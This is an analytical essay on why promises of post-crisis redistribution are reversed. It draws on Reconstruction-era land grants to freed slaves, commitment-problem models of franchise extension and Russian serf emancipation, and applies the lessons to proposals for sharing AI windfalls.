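# Why promised redistribution after economic upheavals gets reversed, and what that implies for AI windfalls

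## Promises to share after an upheaval, and what counts as breaking them

Governments that come through a war, a revolution or an economic collapse often promise to share land, income or legal rights with people who had little of any of them. Some of these promises last for generations, but governments reverse others within a few years, once the emergency that produced them has passed. In the best-known American case, the army settled freed slaves on plantation land along the coast of South Carolina and Georgia in 1865, and President Andrew Johnson ordered such land returned to its former owners that summer.

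Politicians and companies have started to talk of giving the public a share of the profits from artificial intelligence, so it matters again why governments keep some of these promises and not others. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) warn in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that if AI learns to do all economically valuable work, most of the gains may go to a narrow group of people and firms. Noema's *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* adds that if sharing waits until labour markets collapse, the people who need it will have very little bargaining power. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may see sharing as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble turning a profit.

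### Pledges and windfalls

A pledge is a public promise to transfer income, assets or rights to people who do not now hold them. It can appear in a law, a general's order or a company's charter, for example. The definition is this broad because a promise's legal form might help determine whether it lasts.

An AI windfall is a very large profit from AI, or a very large rise in the value of AI assets, beyond what investors needed to put their money in. The idea comes from public finance. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) separates the normal return on capital, which is the return investors require to make a particular investment given its risk, from rents, which are anything above that. A tax on the normal return discourages investment, but a tax on rents does not, because investors would have gone ahead anyway. This is why a windfall looks like a good thing to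 share.

It is hard to tell a windfall from fair pay for risk. Suppose an investor puts $1 billion into each of ten AI companies, nine fail, and the tenth returns $12 billion. The tenth investment alone looks like a windfall of $11 billion. But across all ten, the investor has turned $10 billion into $12 billion, which may be no more than fair pay for the risk. Korinek and Lockwood raise this difficulty themselves.

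*The Windfall Clause* (2019), a proposal that AI firms commit in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits, defines a windfall differently, as profits that a firm could not earn without "fundamental, economically transformative breakthroughs in AI capabilities". The two tests can give different results, because a firm could make a breakthrough and only just recover what it spent, while a monopoly could collect rents for years without a breakthrough. Anyone who promises to share "the windfall" therefore has some room to argue later that there has not been one.

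Redistribution means sharing income after other people have earned it. Predistribution, in the sense that matters most for AI, means spreading ownership before the gains arrive. The political scientist Jacob Hacker, who coined the term for a talk in Oslo in 2011, uses it more broadly. In *Could 'predistribution' shrink America's wealth gap?*, an episode of the radio programme On Point, he also counted minimum wages and stronger unions as predistribution, because they change what people earn before tax. Noema's *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI* (2026) uses the narrower sense, contrasting taxes on AI companies with policies that give the public part ownership of them from the start.

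A pledge of cash out of taxes is easier to undo than a pledge of a share, because someone must be willing to pay the cash every year, whereas a share, once people have it, lasts as long as everyone else leaves it alone. A share can still be taken away, though. The families on the Carolina coast had land rather than an allowance, and Johnson's order still applied to them.

### Five ways to undo a pledge

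A reversal is the undoing of a pledge, whether or not anyone has begun to carry it out. There are five kinds, and an invented country recovering from a civil war can illustrate each.

- Repeal: a new parliament abolishes the monthly payment that the last one granted to war widows.
- Return to former owners: the government divides the great estates among the tenants, and the next president gives the fields back to the landlords.
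- Expiry: parliament caps farm rents for five years, and when the five years are up nobody has the votes to renew the cap.
- Non-enforcement: the law still entitles miners to a tenth of the profits, but the ministry has sacked its inspectors and the mines have stopped paying.
- Erosion: the widows still get their 100 crowns a month, and the price of bread has tripled.

What separates these in practice is who has to do the work. Repeal needs a majority, and the legislators who vote for it do so in public. Expiry moves the burden to the other side. Crooked Timber's *Political Veto Points and the Politics of Drift* (2010), a blog post about American tax cuts with an end date, suggested that the Republicans had perhaps been too clever. With smaller cuts and no end date, their opponents would have had to find the votes for a change, and not they. (Those cuts favoured the rich, but an expiry date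 works the same way on a benefit for the poor.)

Opponents of a pledge can let it erode with even less effort. Political scientists call this policy drift, which *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) defines as a substantial change in a policy's effects without any change in its formal rules. The standard example is a minimum wage that does not rise with prices. People who gain from drift need only block updates to the policy, and voters rarely trace the loss to anyone in particular.

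Fast growth would make this worse. Growiec and his co-authors point out that a basic income fixed in money terms would quickly become irrelevant in a growing economy, and that owners of capital would have reason to lobby for it to rise more slowly than their own income. If average income grew by 20% a year, a fixed payment would lose more than four-fifths of its value relative to that average within ten years, even if no one cut it.

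The kinds are not always easy to tell apart. Galvin and Hacker count it as drift when the number of inspectors fails to keep up with the number of workplaces, but a worker whose employer is never inspected could reasonably call that non-enforcement. A workable rule is to call a case drift if officials still apply the policy in full but conditions have changed, and non-enforcement if they no longer apply it in full.

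Gravey and Jordan's *Policy dismantling at EU level* uses a different classification, borrowed from Bauer and Knill, based on whether politicians decided to cut a policy and whether they want the public to notice. Active dismantling is an open decision to cut. In arena shifting, politicians hide the decision by handing the policy to another level of government. In dismantling by default, they decide nothing and let the policy decay. In symbolic dismantling, they announce cuts but never make them, which is not a reversal because recipients keep what they had. The danger of arena shifting is easy to underestimate because recipients lose nothing until the new authority repeals the policy or stops enforcing it.

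### What is not a reversal

People often call a promise broken when nobody made one. In the summer of 2026 President Trump said he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public", but he gave no details. OpenAI calls the proposals in its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) "early and exploratory". If nothing comes of either, the public will be disappointed, but nobody will have broken a promise. The settlers of 1865 did have a promise, in a general's written order.

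A programme can also simply fail. After the Civil War the new southern state governments gave lavish aid to railways, hoping that growth would benefit both black and white southerners. In *Reconstruction*, the historian Eric Foner describes the results as corruption, rising taxes and the loss of many white voters. The policy was bad, but it was at least partly an honest attempt, and the governments did spend the money. Cases are harder to judge when opponents declare a programme a failure in order to end it. The test is then whether the programme had the money and time to work before they stepped in.

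Finally, the people who benefit from a pledge sometimes agree to change it. Pensioners might accept a later retirement age in return for payments that rise with prices. But their consent counts only if they could have refused. In 1865 and 1866 the southern states required freed people to sign yearly labour contracts and treated those without work as vagrants, whom officials could hire out to white landowners. A signature on such a contract is poor evidence that the signer had given up hope of getting a farm.

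### Reconstruction in outline

Reconstruction usually refers to the years from 1865 to 1877, when the federal government brought the defeated southern states back into the Union and tried to settle what freedom would mean for about 4 million former slaves. According to the National Park Service, 3.5 million of them were in Confederate territory and 500,000 were in the border states, which allowed slavery but had not left the Union. The Thirteenth Amendment to the Constitution abolished slavery in December 1865, except as a punishment for crime.

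By then Abraham Lincoln was dead and Andrew Johnson, a Tennessean who had owned slaves, was president. Johnson pardoned most of the former Confederates and gave them back their property, apart from the slaves. He also let white voters alone elect the new southern governments, which passed the labour laws described above, known as the Black Codes. Congress, where the Republicans had large majorities, refused to seat the members the South elected. In 1866 it passed a Civil Rights Act over Johnson's veto. In 1867 it divided the South into five military districts and told the army to register black men as voters. The House of Representatives impeached Johnson the following year, and the Senate came within one vote of removing him.

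The Fourteenth Amendment (1868) made everyone born in the country a citizen, with a right to the equal protection of the laws, and the Fifteenth (1870) forbade the states to deny anyone the vote because of race. Many black men soon held office. Downs and Masur (2017), in *The Era of Reconstruction, 1861-1900*, estimate that about 2,000 held local office between the Civil War and the end of the century.

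Many white southerners resisted with fraud and violence, most notoriously through the Ku Klux Klan. Federal troops and prosecutors broke the Klan in 1871. But a depression began in 1873, the Democrats swept the congressional elections of 1874, and President Ulysses Grant grew wary of sending soldiers to defend Republican state governments that northern voters no longer cared much about. The Supreme Court was also reading the new amendments narrowly. After the disputed presidential election of 1876, the two parties struck a bargain that made the Republican, Rutherford Hayes, president and gave the Democrats control of the last southern states they did not already hold. The troops returned to their barracks, leaving the protection of black voters to state governments run by those voters' opponents, which comes close to what Bauer and Knill mean by arena shifting.

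Downs and Masur note that black men kept voting and winning local office in many places after 1877 and through the 1880s, which is one reason they date the period from 1861 to 1900. In the 1890s, southern Democrats passed a wave of laws to shut black voters out, with devices such as poll taxes and literacy tests, and in 1898 the Supreme Court upheld Mississippi's. The last black congressman of the era, George White of North Carolina, left office in 1901.

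So promises from the same period were reversed in two different ways. A presidential order returned the land to its former owners. Lack of enforcement weakened the right to vote, although CUNY's textbook chapter *Reconstruction* stresses that all three amendments "remained on the books".

### Reasoning from a few cases

One way to find out why some pledges last is to compare a few of them. Galvin and Hacker's study of drift is a good model for choosing cases. They picked four American policies (labour law, health care, welfare and disability insurance) so that drift had expanded some and shrunk others, and Congress had eventually rewritten some and left others alone. They acknowledge that four cases do not cover everything. Because drift had affected all four, the study can show the effects of drift but not its causes, which would require a comparison with policies that had not drifted.

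Studying only broken promises can lead to the same mistake. Even if every broken promise came out of a war, that would not show that wartime promises do not last, because the kept ones may have come out of wars as well. Broken promises are also easier to remember, since a pension that arrives every month for fifty years does not make the news.

European environmental law shows that a threatened policy can survive for a long time, though the parallel is loose because these were regulations and not transfers of wealth. Gravey and Jordan followed attempts to weaken it from 1992 to 2016, beginning with a British list of 37 existing directives and regulations to repeal or cut back. Very little came of these attempts. Some were only for show, and the serious ones could not build a coalition large enough to get through the EU's procedures. Reconstruction also left some gains. In his farewell speech,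 White counted almost a billion dollars of property that black Americans had accumulated since the end of slavery, along with 20,000 churches and thousands of schools.

The small number of cases is a more serious limitation. Whether a pledge lasts might depend on whether the recipients can defend their property in court, whether they can vote, whether the former owners have kept their influence, and whether the law has an end date. These four conditions can combine in sixteen ways, so half a dozen cases cannot cover them all. The cases are also not independent, since the land and the vote of the 1860s involved the same people and many of the same enemies. A handful of cases can still show, step by step, how a particular pledge was undone, and can disprove a rule that claims to have no exceptions.

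The same promise can look kept or broken depending on when one judges it. The Fifteenth Amendment would have looked kept to an observer in 1872 and broken to one in 1905, and the federal government enforced it again only under pressure from the civil rights movement of the 1960s.

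## Why a promise made under pressure may not be believed

The federal government enforced the Fifteenth Amendment when it came under pressure and neglected it when the pressure eased. People who see this coming will discount a pledge when they hear it. Economists call this a commitment problem. A promise is hard to believe when whoever made it will later be free to break it and have reason to, even if the promise is sincere. A landlord with a crowd at his gate may honestly mean to lower the rents, but find a year later, when the crowd has gone, that he would rather have the money. Tenants who foresee this may decide to burn the house down while they have the chance.

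*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) uses a formal model of this problem to explain why the rich men who governed Western Europe in the nineteenth century gave poorer men the vote, although the new voters were likely to tax them. If the rich feared a revolution, paying the poor to stay quiet would have been cheaper. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the poor would not have believed that the payments would continue. The poor had power only while they could threaten a revolt, because the law gave them no say over taxes. The vote gave them a legal say that would last after the threat had passed.

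### The premises

The model has a rich elite and a poor majority, and at the start the elite sets the taxes. Everyone owns some capital and lives on the income from it. The government must tax all income at a single rate and pay everyone the same transfer, so taxes redistribute from the rich to the poor. Taxes have a ceiling because owners can move their capital into informal production, which earns less but which the state cannot tax.

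The poor can also revolt. A revolt always succeeds and costs the rich everything they own, but it destroys part of the capital that the poor hope to take. In calm periods it would destroy all of it, so nobody tries. In a crisis, such as a war or a depression, enough would survive to make a revolt worthwhile. A crisis comes with the same probability, q, in every period, whatever happened in the last one. A low q means that the poor are seldom a danger, perhaps because they are badly organised. (AI could lower q, for instance by making strikes cheaper for employers to sit out.)

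In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, each period begins with everyone learning whether there is a crisis. The elite then either gives the poor the vote or keeps power and sets a tax, and the poor decide whether to revolt. Once the poor have the vote, they set the tax at the highest rate that does not lead people to hide their capital. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the elite can never take the vote back.

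If the elite keeps power, it sets the tax at zero once the crisis is over, because it has nothing to fear until the next one. The poor know this, so when the elite offers them a transfer during a crisis, they expect to receive it only then and in later crises. That can be enough to keep the peace if crises are frequent. If they are rare, the elite has to offer something that will last through calm periods, and in the model that can only be the vote.

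### A worked example

Suppose that each unit of capital earns 1 in the market and 0.5 in untaxed work. A tax above 50% would drive all capital into untaxed work, so 50% is the highest workable rate. The poor are 80% of the population and own 1 unit of capital each, while the rich own 21 each, so the average is 5. People value income one period from now at 0.9 times the same income today (the discount factor). A revolt in a crisis leaves 40% of the capital intact.

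Without transfers, a poor person lives on 1 per period. With the vote, the poor set the tax at 50%, so each keeps half of their own income, or 0.5, and receives half of the average income of 5, or 2.5, for a total of 3. A revolt leaves only 40% of total income, or 2 per head of the whole population. The poor are 80% of the population and share it among themselves, so each gets 2.5.

| Outcome | Poor person, per period | Rich person, per period |
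|---|---|---|
| No transfers | 1 | 21 |
| Vote for all, 50% tax | 3 | 13 |
| Revolt | 2.5 | 0 |

The poor prefer having the vote to revolting, and revolting to going without transfers. The rich would much rather lose 8 than 21.

If the elite keep power and promise the largest possible transfer in every crisis, a poor person gets 3 in a crisis and 1 in a calm period. With a discount factor of 0.9, the present period has a weight of 0.1 and all later periods together have a weight of 0.9. The present is a crisis, so it contributes 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Later periods bring 1 + 2q on average, so they contribute 0.9 + 1.8q. The promise is therefore worth 1.2 + 1.8q per period, and it prevents a revolt only if this is at least 2.5, which requires a q of about 0.72 or more. If a crisis comes in one period out of five (q = 0.2), the promise is worth only 1.56, and the poor will revolt unless they get the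 vote.

In general, temporary transfers are enough if

B·h + (A − B)·H − β(1 − q)(A − B)(H − h) ≥ μ·A·H / λ

where A and B are the market and untaxed returns, h is a poor person's capital, H is average capital, β is the discount factor, μ is the share of capital that survives a revolt and λ is the poor share of the population. The left side is what the promise is worth per period, and the right side is what a revolt would bring.

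Inequality makes the promise harder to believe. If the rich owned 6 each instead of 21, a revolt would leave the poor with 1, what they already have, so the rich would not need to promise anything. If the rich owned 11 each, the promise would work for any q above about 0.44.

Surprisingly, a better organised majority, which has a higher q, is less likely to get the vote. Its frequent threats make the elite's promises of money credible, so the elite can keep power by paying. Acemoglu and Robinson think this is why Germany, which had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe, got a welfare state from Bismarck while landlords and industrialists kept control of the government. In Britain and France, where the labour movement was weaker, governments extended the vote.

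The original paper also concluded that whenever q is below the threshold, the elite gives the poor the vote at the first crisis. That was too strong, and Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) revised it in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction*. In the example, if the poor expect to get the vote at the next crisis, then for any q above about 0.21 they do better to accept a transfer now and wait than to revolt. But if the elite knows they will wait, it has no reason to give them the vote now or at the next crisis, so they should not have waited. Between about 0.21 and 0.72, neither "always give the vote" nor "never give it" is a stable policy. Each side has to act unpredictably, and sometimes there is a revolt. At q = 0.2 the original conclusion narrowly holds, because waiting is worth 2.49 per period to the poor and a revolt is worth 2.5.

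### Whether reputation can do the same job

So far, both sides have acted as if they had no memory. Real governments deal with the same people for decades, and one that breaks a promise will have a harder time getting people to believe the next. Acemoglu and Robinson model this in an appendix. The elite promises a transfer in calm periods too, though a smaller one than in a crisis. If it ever stops paying, the poor will no longer believe its promises, and at the next crisis they will revolt unless they get the vote.

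In the example, this helps by lowering the threshold for q from about 0.72 to about 0.27, but at 0.2 the promise still fails. To keep the poor from revolting, the elite would have to tax at about 33% in calm periods. A rich person's income is worth 15.3 per period if the elite keeps to this, and 15.9 if it stops paying and gives up the vote at the next crisis. Stopping is worth more because the punishment is, on average, five periods away.

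This result depends on how patient the elite is. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.9, keeping the promise is worth 15.1 and breaking it 14.7, so the elite keeps it. Repeated dealing can therefore make a promise credible without any change in who holds power, provided that the people who made it expect to be around, and to care, when the consequences of breaking it arrive. The elite in the model lives for ever, but politicians leave office, and a successor may feel little obligation to keep someone else's promise, as Andrew Johnson did with the general's land order of 1865.

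Reputation also makes a promise believable only if the people it was made to can punish whoever breaks it. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the poor act together, because the poor can deny a share of the spoils to anyone who stays at home. They set aside the problem that each person may stay at home because they expect the others to. Everyone would know that scattered people with no organisation of their own would struggle to carry out a threat of punishment, even in a crisis.

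### Did fear of revolt really widen the vote?

Acemoglu and Robinson's own evidence is mostly historical. Riots and strikes came before the British reforms of 1832 and 1867, and redistribution came after the later reforms. Taxes rose from 8% of Britain's national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900. Sweden had no redistribution before 1920, two years after its decisive reform. The order of events fits the model, though Britain might have built schools anyway as its industrial economy grew.

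They also quote Earl Grey, the prime minister behind the 1832 act, as saying that the principle of his reform was to prevent the need for revolution. Osborne (2017), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, checked the parliamentary record and found that the quotation joins statements from two occasions and misdates one of them. He also argues that by "revolution" Grey meant a drastic change in the electoral system, such as universal suffrage, and not an uprising. On that reading, Grey was offering a small reform to prevent a large one, not buying peace with a lasting transfer of power.

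The 1832 act can show whether politicians feared revolt, but it is a poor test of whether they gave the vote to make a promise believable. It gave the vote in towns to men who occupied property worth £10 a year, and left some 23 million people without it. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that in their model a reform that leaves the poor a minority of voters has no value as a commitment, although they think the model could include a middle class.

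In March 1831 Britain's Reform Bill passed a crucial reading in the House of Commons by 302 votes to 301. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, by Aidt and Franck, examines why members voted as they did. It compares them by the violence, petitions and public meetings near their constituencies, and by what each stood to gain or lose from the new map of seats. Violence in towns made members somewhat more likely to vote for reform, but violence in the countryside did not. Peaceful agitation mattered more than fear of revolution, and self-interest also played a part. Because the majority was a single vote, any one of these influences could have decided the result.

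Other work on the same reform fits Acemoglu and Robinson's argument better. Aidt and Franck had earlier found that candidates who favoured reform did much better in the 1831 election in places near rural riots. They also describe a study by Dasgupta and Ziblatt, which found that British government bond yields rose with the unrest before the reform and fell straight after it passed, suggesting that investors thought a danger had gone.

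Rivalry within the elite is another explanation for reform. In 1867 Benjamin Disraeli, a Conservative, carried a wider reform than the Liberal one he had helped to defeat the year before, and he may have hoped that the new voters would support his party. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt this explanation. The reform increased the electorate by 145% in the towns, where Conservatives were weak, and by 45% in the counties, where they were strong, and the Conservatives lost the next election. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that both parties thought reform inevitable and fought over its terms.

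In Langtry's theory (*Why do elites extend property rights*, 2024), the elite extends property rights without facing any threat. People produce little if they expect the elite to seize it. If the elite admits more people and gives them secure property, loot is split among more members, while a road or a court still serves everyone at once. Suppose each unit spent on public goods is worth 0.01 to each person. Once the elite has 100 members, seizing a unit gives each of them at most 0.01, so they gain nothing by seizing it instead of spending it on public goods. The promise is credible because those who made it no longer want to break it, and outsiders then have a reason to invest. Langtry thinks this fits China's reforms after 1978 better than nineteenth-century Europe. But the elite never admits more people than it needs to, so some people never get secure property.

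The broadest challenge comes from Treisman's *Democracy by mistake* (2020). He studied 270 episodes of democratisation between 1800 and 2015, using eight definitions of democratisation, and checked whether each fitted any of five theories in which rulers choose to share power. The theory that rulers democratise to commit themselves to redistribution probably or very probably fitted about 5% of cases, with South Africa in 1994 the clearest example. At least one of the five theories fitted 29%. In 74%, rulers had made at least one serious mistake that made democracy more likely. For example, King Louis-Philippe of France refused even a modest extension of the vote in 1848 and lost his throne, and General Pinochet called a referendum in Chile because he was sure he would win it.

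Treisman does not deny that threats matter, since popular unrest came before 75% to 84% of these episodes. But in many cases the crowd overthrew the ruler, and his successors brought in democracy. Other protests had nothing to do with redistribution. Treisman reports that Art's earlier study of 16 Western democratisations similarly found good evidence that fear of revolution had widened the vote in only two cases, and ambiguous evidence in another three.

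Treisman's method probably overstates the role of mistakes. He counts an action as a mistake if a better one was available, which is easier to judge afterwards, and a single mistake puts the whole episode in that category, even if a ruler later chose reform deliberately. A second person coded 14 of the cases from the same sources and agreed on all 12 that Treisman had attributed to mistakes, but that shows only that the rules are clear. Even so, 5% is very low for such an influential theory.

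Treisman's findings leave the reasoning about money intact. He shows that rulers seldom hand over power in order to make a promise credible, but not that people believe, or should believe, promises from rulers who keep all the power. If anything, his findings give less reason to hope that a frightened elite will see the logic and give up control, since most elites seem to have held on until they lost power through their own mistakes.

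### Russia after the serfs

Russia allows a closer test because its government made several promises to peasants within a few years and recorded their reactions. In 1856, after defeat in the Crimean War, Tsar Alexander II warned the Moscow nobility that if the government did not abolish serfdom, the serfs might do it themselves. Five years later he freed the serfs. According to the model, this concession should have calmed them.

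Russia's emancipation of the serfs in 1861 increased unrest instead of reducing it. *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?* (Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen, 2013) uses data on peasant disturbances to compare former serfs with peasants who had lived on state or royal land, before and after the reform. Unrest rose sharply among the former serfs, with no such rise among the other peasants. The records show 1,357 disturbances from 1861 to 1863.

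Finkel and colleagues blame the way the government carried out the tsar's promised reform. The serfs got personal freedom at once, but the landowners, who had the most to lose, drew up the charters that settled how much land each village could use and what it would pay. Villages that bought land had to pay the state back over 49 years. Where the soil was good, landowners often cut the existing plots and kept the best fields, and the unrest was worst there. At first a charter needed the peasants' agreement, but eventually the authorities put charters into effect without it.

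The tsar's government improved its terms for peasants only where a rival was offering better ones. In 1863 rebels in Poland promised free land to peasants in the neighbouring provinces. The government responded by cutting the payments there by 20% and enlarging the plots, by 24% in Lithuania and Belarus and by 18% in western Ukraine. Peasants in the Russian heartland, who had no rival offer, got neither concession.

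In 1864 the government also created elected district assemblies, called zemstva, which could raise taxes and spend them on schools and health care. Peasants had more seats in some districts than in others. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Castañeda Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2017) compares the number of peasant seats in 365 districts with the frequency of peasant unrest there from 1851 to 1863. It relies on variation in unrest that came from the past extent of serfdom and from religious divisions, because records of unrest are patchy and unrest and seats might have had common causes. This method assumes that serfdom and religious divisions did not affect the seats in any other way. That is debatable, because old serf districts had many nobles, who had their own views about peasant power.

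Castañeda Dower and colleagues found that peasants received fewer seats where they had rebelled more often. Most theories imply the reverse, but this matches the strange effect of q in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. The model's explanation for that effect did not hold up, however. Where peasants had no assembly, only the threat of unrest could win them anything, so restless districts should have got more from the government. Yet the link between unrest and the growth of rural schools was more negative in districts without assemblies than in those with them. Restless peasants got less power, as the model implies, but they were not compensated for it. This may be because the government disliked them.

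### When sharing power makes things worse

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite always gives way in the end, because a revolt is certain to succeed and the elite would lose everything. Paine (2024) changes this in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, pointing out that giving people power usually makes them more dangerous as well as more secure. A rebel leader who becomes a minister is also better placed to overthrow the government. In Chad, a 1979 peace deal gave one of the warring parties the defence ministry. The minister used his troops to attack the government, and by 1982 he had won.

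Suppose a revolt would succeed half the time and the opposition would settle for half of the country's income. If the ruler shares power, the revolt's chance of success rises to three-quarters, and the opposition will then settle for no less than three-quarters of the income. The ruler can share power and keep a quarter, or fight now, while the odds are even. If fighting destroys a fifth of the economy, he gets half of the remaining 80% on average, or 40%, so he fights. A deal that both sides prefer to war may exist, but the commitment problem is now the opposition's, because it cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength.

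Paine also finds that an opposition that expects a future deal to make it stronger may accept a temporary payment now and wait, and the waiting can end in revolt. But the same gain in strength can help keep a promise once someone has made it. People who have gained the means to resist can make it harder for rulers to go back on a promise by reshuffling ministers, closing parliaments or ignoring judges. Whether a share of power helps keep a promise or breaks it depends on whether the new strength helps its holders more in defending what they have or in taking more.

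The original model's weakest assumption is that the elite cannot take the vote back. Reconstruction shows that they can, and Acemoglu and Robinson soon dropped the assumption. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2000) lets the elite mount a coup when a recession leaves them with less to lose from one. The poor would like to prevent this by promising low taxes, but they too would raise taxes again once the danger had passed. Very unequal countries may therefore swing between democracy and dictatorship. Argentina had effective universal male suffrage from 1912, lost its democracy to a coup in 1930, restored it in 1946, and went through two more cycles before 1983. Acemoglu and Robinson later also considered elites that leave the vote in place and buy back their influence over policy.

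So it matters how hard each kind of promise is to undo. Acemoglu and Robinson observe that pension programmes seem harder to cut than other redistribution, and suggest that their founders may have intended this. They also argue that giving people assets such as land or schooling can protect democracy if it is hard to reverse, because people with more assets have less reason to tax the rich, and the rich then have less reason to back a coup. The danger comes between the announcement and the transfer, when the owners know what is coming and still have the means to stop it. Acemoglu and Robinson cite the coups in Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973.

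## Land given to freed slaves without secure title

For most of 1865, freed families on the coast of South Carolina and Georgia farmed land they had been promised, but they had no title that a court would uphold, and the former owners wanted the land back. What happened to the families depended largely on what kind of right they had received and whether the person who granted it had the authority to do so.

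### Permission from a general

When General William T. Sherman reached Savannah in December 1864, thousands of freed slaves were following his army, and he could not feed them on his next campaign. On January 12 he and Edwin Stanton, the secretary of war, met twenty black leaders, most of them ministers. *Who Owns This Land* (O'Malley and Carr, 1999) reports that the leaders said freed people wanted their own land above all. Four days later Sherman issued Field Order No. 15, which Lincoln had already approved, according to the New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Sherman's Field Order No. 15*.

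*Sherman's Special Field Order, No. 15* set aside land for freed slaves on the sea islands south of Charleston, in the abandoned rice fields along the rivers for thirty miles inland, and in the country along the St. Johns River in Florida. Each family could have up to 40 acres of farmland. The army would protect the settlers until they could protect themselves or Congress settled the question of title. An inspector, General Rufus Saxton, would give the head of each family a written "possessory title", subject to the president's approval.

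A possessory title is a right to occupy land. Full ownership, which American lawyers call fee simple, also lets the holder sell the land or leave it to children, and it does not lapse when a government changes its policy. Sherman commanded an army in enemy territory, so he could decide who used the land his army held, but not who owned it. He wrote to President Johnson in February 1866 that he had known this and had meant the titles to be "good so long as war and military power lasted". The article *Forty Acres and a Mule* suggests that Sherman wrote with the public in mind, since the *New York Times* printed the letter the next day. The letter suited Johnson, who was then returning the land, so it is weak evidence of what Sherman intended a year earlier. But the wording of the order supports Sherman's account, because it left the final decision to the president and Congress.

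By June 1865, about 40,000 people had settled on some 485,000 acres, according to Milestone Documents' *William T. Sherman*. Many believed the land was now theirs, and some had papers for it. In 2024 the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, and its partners published *40 Acres and a Lie* in Mother Jones, after using AI to help search 1.8 million digitised government records. The reporters identified 1,250 freed people who had received plots of 4 to 40 acres, and found 143 of the titles. One man, named Jackson, received 4 acres at Grove Hill in Georgia on April 20, 1865. His plot lay in the rice fields where he had worked as a slave, according to the reporters' account, which Bunk reprints.

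The investigation shows that the government did hand over some land, contrary to the common belief that it only made promises. It does not show how many settlers had papers. Even if all 1,250 people headed families of five, they would account for only about 6,000 of the 40,000 settlers, and the surviving records may be incomplete.

### What Congress offered in March 1865

Congress had the authority to settle the question of title that Sherman had left open. On March 3 it passed *An Act to establish a Bureau for the Relief of Freedmen*, which created the Freedmen's Bureau within the War Department. The Bureau could assign up to 40 acres of abandoned or confiscated land to any freedman, or to any white southern refugee who had stayed loyal to the Union. The occupant could rent the land for three years at no more than 6% of its 1860 value a year, and could buy it at that value at any time. Forty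 acres valued at $10 an acre would have cost at most $24 a year to rent and $400 to buy.

However, a buyer would get only "such title thereto as the United States can convey". The government had no title to land that its owner had merely abandoned. Even confiscation gave it title only until the rebel owner died, a limit Congress had set in 1862 at Lincoln's insistence. The owner's heirs could then claim the farm, even if a settler had paid the full price.

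The Bureau also answered to the president, who could change its policy without asking Congress, and its authority was due to expire a year after the war. It held only about 858,000 acres in 1865, roughly 1% of the land in the Confederacy, which would have made about 21,000 full plots for 4 million former slaves.

### How the owners got it back

Congress did not meet between April, when Johnson took office, and December. In May, his *Proclamation of Amnesty and Pardon for the Confederate States* required former rebels to swear loyalty to be pardoned, and it did not restore property that the government had already gone to court to confiscate. People with more than $20,000 of taxable property, a group that would have included many of the coastal planters, had to ask him for an individual pardon, and he granted these freely.

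General Oliver Howard, head of the Freedmen's Bureau, tried to keep the land out of reach of the pardons. In July he sent his officers Circular 13, with instructions to set aside land under the March law, but Johnson made him withdraw it. *Circular No. 15*, which Howard signed and Johnson approved on September 12, let pardoned owners reclaim abandoned land if they could prove it had been theirs. It counted land as confiscated only after a federal court had condemned it and the government had sold it. This was more generous to owners than the May proclamation, which did not return plantations whose confiscation cases had started but not finished. The circular treated those plantations as abandoned, so pardoned owners could reclaim them. The settlers could stay until they had harvested their crops, unless the owner paid them for their work and expenses.

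Saxton had protested in a letter to Howard a week earlier. He said the government's faith was "solemnly pledged" to the settlers and predicted that Congress would treat Sherman's order as binding law. Howard replied that returning the land was the best that could be done. He now hoped that freed people would buy land from private owners.

In October Johnson sent Howard to the coast with orders, according to a National Library of Medicine catalogue note, to find an arrangement that would satisfy both sides. On Edisto Island, in South Carolina, Howard told a crowded church that the planters would get their land back, and asked the islanders to work for them. The islanders chose a committee, Henry Bram, Ishmael Moultrie and Yates Sampson, who wrote to Howard and then to Johnson. They argued that they had worked this land as slaves and stayed loyal to the Union, and that the government had promised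 them homesteads. They wrote that without land they could step into the road or into the sea, or stay and work as they had before. They told Johnson they were ready to pay for the land.

The Edisto committee was asking to buy a title that the March law had formally offered them. But they had nothing to bargain with, since Black men in South Carolina could not vote until 1867 and refusing them did Johnson no political harm.

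Freed people who had papers for their land kept it somewhat longer. In the *Report of General Howard, Commissioner of the Freedmen's Bureau*, printed in a Baltimore newspaper in January 1866, Howard wrote that he had returned plantations that freed people merely occupied, but none that the Bureau had formally allotted under Sherman's order. That month Johnson removed Saxton from his post. By February the Bureau had returned 393,000 of its 858,000 acres across the South, and soldiers later evicted settlers on the coast who refused to leave.

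### The veto and the law of 1866

In February 1866 Congress passed a bill that would have let Sherman's settlers stay until January 1868, three years after the order. Johnson vetoed it, arguing in his *Veto Message on Freedmen and Refugee Relief Bureau Legislation* that the war was over, that the southern states had no members in Congress to speak for them, and that the government had never bought homes for poor white people. He also objected that the bill took land from its owners without a court case, in violation of the Constitution's guarantee of due process.

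The last argument was the strongest, since even a rebel was entitled to a hearing. But Johnson had helped create the difficulty, because his pardons removed the grounds for most confiscation cases. Congress could also have paid the owners for the land, which the Constitution allows.

The Senate fell two votes short of overriding the veto. In July Congress passed a second bill and overrode Johnson's veto the same day he issued it. With this bill, Congress largely gave up on keeping the settlers where they were. Owners could reclaim the land once the settlers had harvested that year's crops and been paid for any improvements. In exchange, settlers with a valid claim under Sherman's order could lease 20 acres near Beaufort, South Carolina, for six years, with the right to buy them for no more than $1.50 an acre.

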